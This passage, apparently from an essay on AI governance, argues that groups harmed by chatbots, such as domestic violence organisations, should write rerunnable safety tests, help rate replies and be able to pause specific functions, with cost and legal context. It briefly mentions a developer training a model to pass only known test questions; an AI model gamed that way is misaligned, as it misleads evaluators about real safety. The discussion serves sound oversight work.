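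Harmed groups don't need to help write every criterion. Most of a chatbot's rules concern matters such as tone, where a mistake is a nuisance and the user can ask for something different. OpenAI has dropped most of its detailed guidance on style for a similar reason and lets style adapt to what people prefer. Harmed groups could concentrate on the few areas where a bad reply could lead to someone losing their life, liberty, home or safety. For a woman hiding from an abuser, that might mean involving a domestic violence organisation in each large country where the chatbot's developer operates, because the right helpline and legal advice differ from place to place.

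Speed is a more serious objection. A company may want to release a model in weeks, while a charity may need months to consult its members. The ECNL framework quotes Lindsey Andersen of Business for Social Responsibility, a group that advises companies, calling the pace of product development a key challenge. Andersen suggests using the research companies already do with their users. That would be quick but would miss people harmed by someone else's use of the product.

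Tests that the developer can rerun are a better answer. A domestic violence organisation could spend six months writing tests for what a chatbot must never do for a stalker, and the developer could then run them on each new model within hours. This slow work would happen once, with a review every year or so, and wouldn't hold up each release. The organisation would have to keep some of the test questions secret, or the developer could train its model to pass those questions and no others.

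Automatic marking would make this cheaper, but Samiksha's results give reason not to rely on it alone. Hamna and colleagues suggest that language models do most of the rating and people check the most important or risky cases. As a minimum protection, people from the harmed group should also mark a sample of the replies, so that the developer can measure how often the automatic judge disagrees with them.

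A large company could probably afford to pay raters. Samiksha paid 20 rupees for each evaluation in its first health test. If all 100,000 evaluations in the larger project cost the same, the raters' pay would come to two million rupees, or roughly $20,000. Recruitment, training and checking would add to this, wages are higher in many other countries, and the company would have to pay again for each new model. Hamna and colleagues think using only human raters would cost too much for anyone who wanted to test dozens or hundreds of models.

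Community organisations' lack of time may limit this work sooner than companies' budgets do. The five organisations in Samiksha had time for a few hour-long sessions but not for writing and scoring answers, and they were unpaid. The researchers plan to pay such organisations as the project grows. A developer that wants a charity's help every year should pay it through an independent body, so that the charity can criticise the developer without risking its income.

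The power to pause is harder to justify when millions of people depend on a product. Mushkani's version limits the damage because it applies to one function at a time. An organisation could suspend a chatbot's ability to search for people's addresses while users could still ask it for recipes. The pause should end after a fixed period unless a regulator or court extends it, since the organisation might be wrong and the pause also blocks people who search for addresses for innocent reasons.

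Any test written in advance will miss some harms, because nobody can name a harm that a new ability hasn't yet caused, and some groups have no organisation to speak for them. For these people, a good complaints process matters more than a seat on a panel. It must accept complaints from people without an account, such as the woman in hiding, who isn't a customer. Under Mushkani's proposal, each report of harm would also become a test in the ledger.

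European law doesn't currently require any of this of a chatbot's maker. Certain organisations that use high-risk systems must assess those systems' effects on fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, but they don't have to let harmed groups set minimum protections. If a company adopted the whole arrangement voluntarily, the man looking for his former partner could switch to a competitor that hadn't. A regulator could prevent that by making every chatbot on the market pass the same minimum tests, but it would have little control over a model he had already downloaded to his computer.
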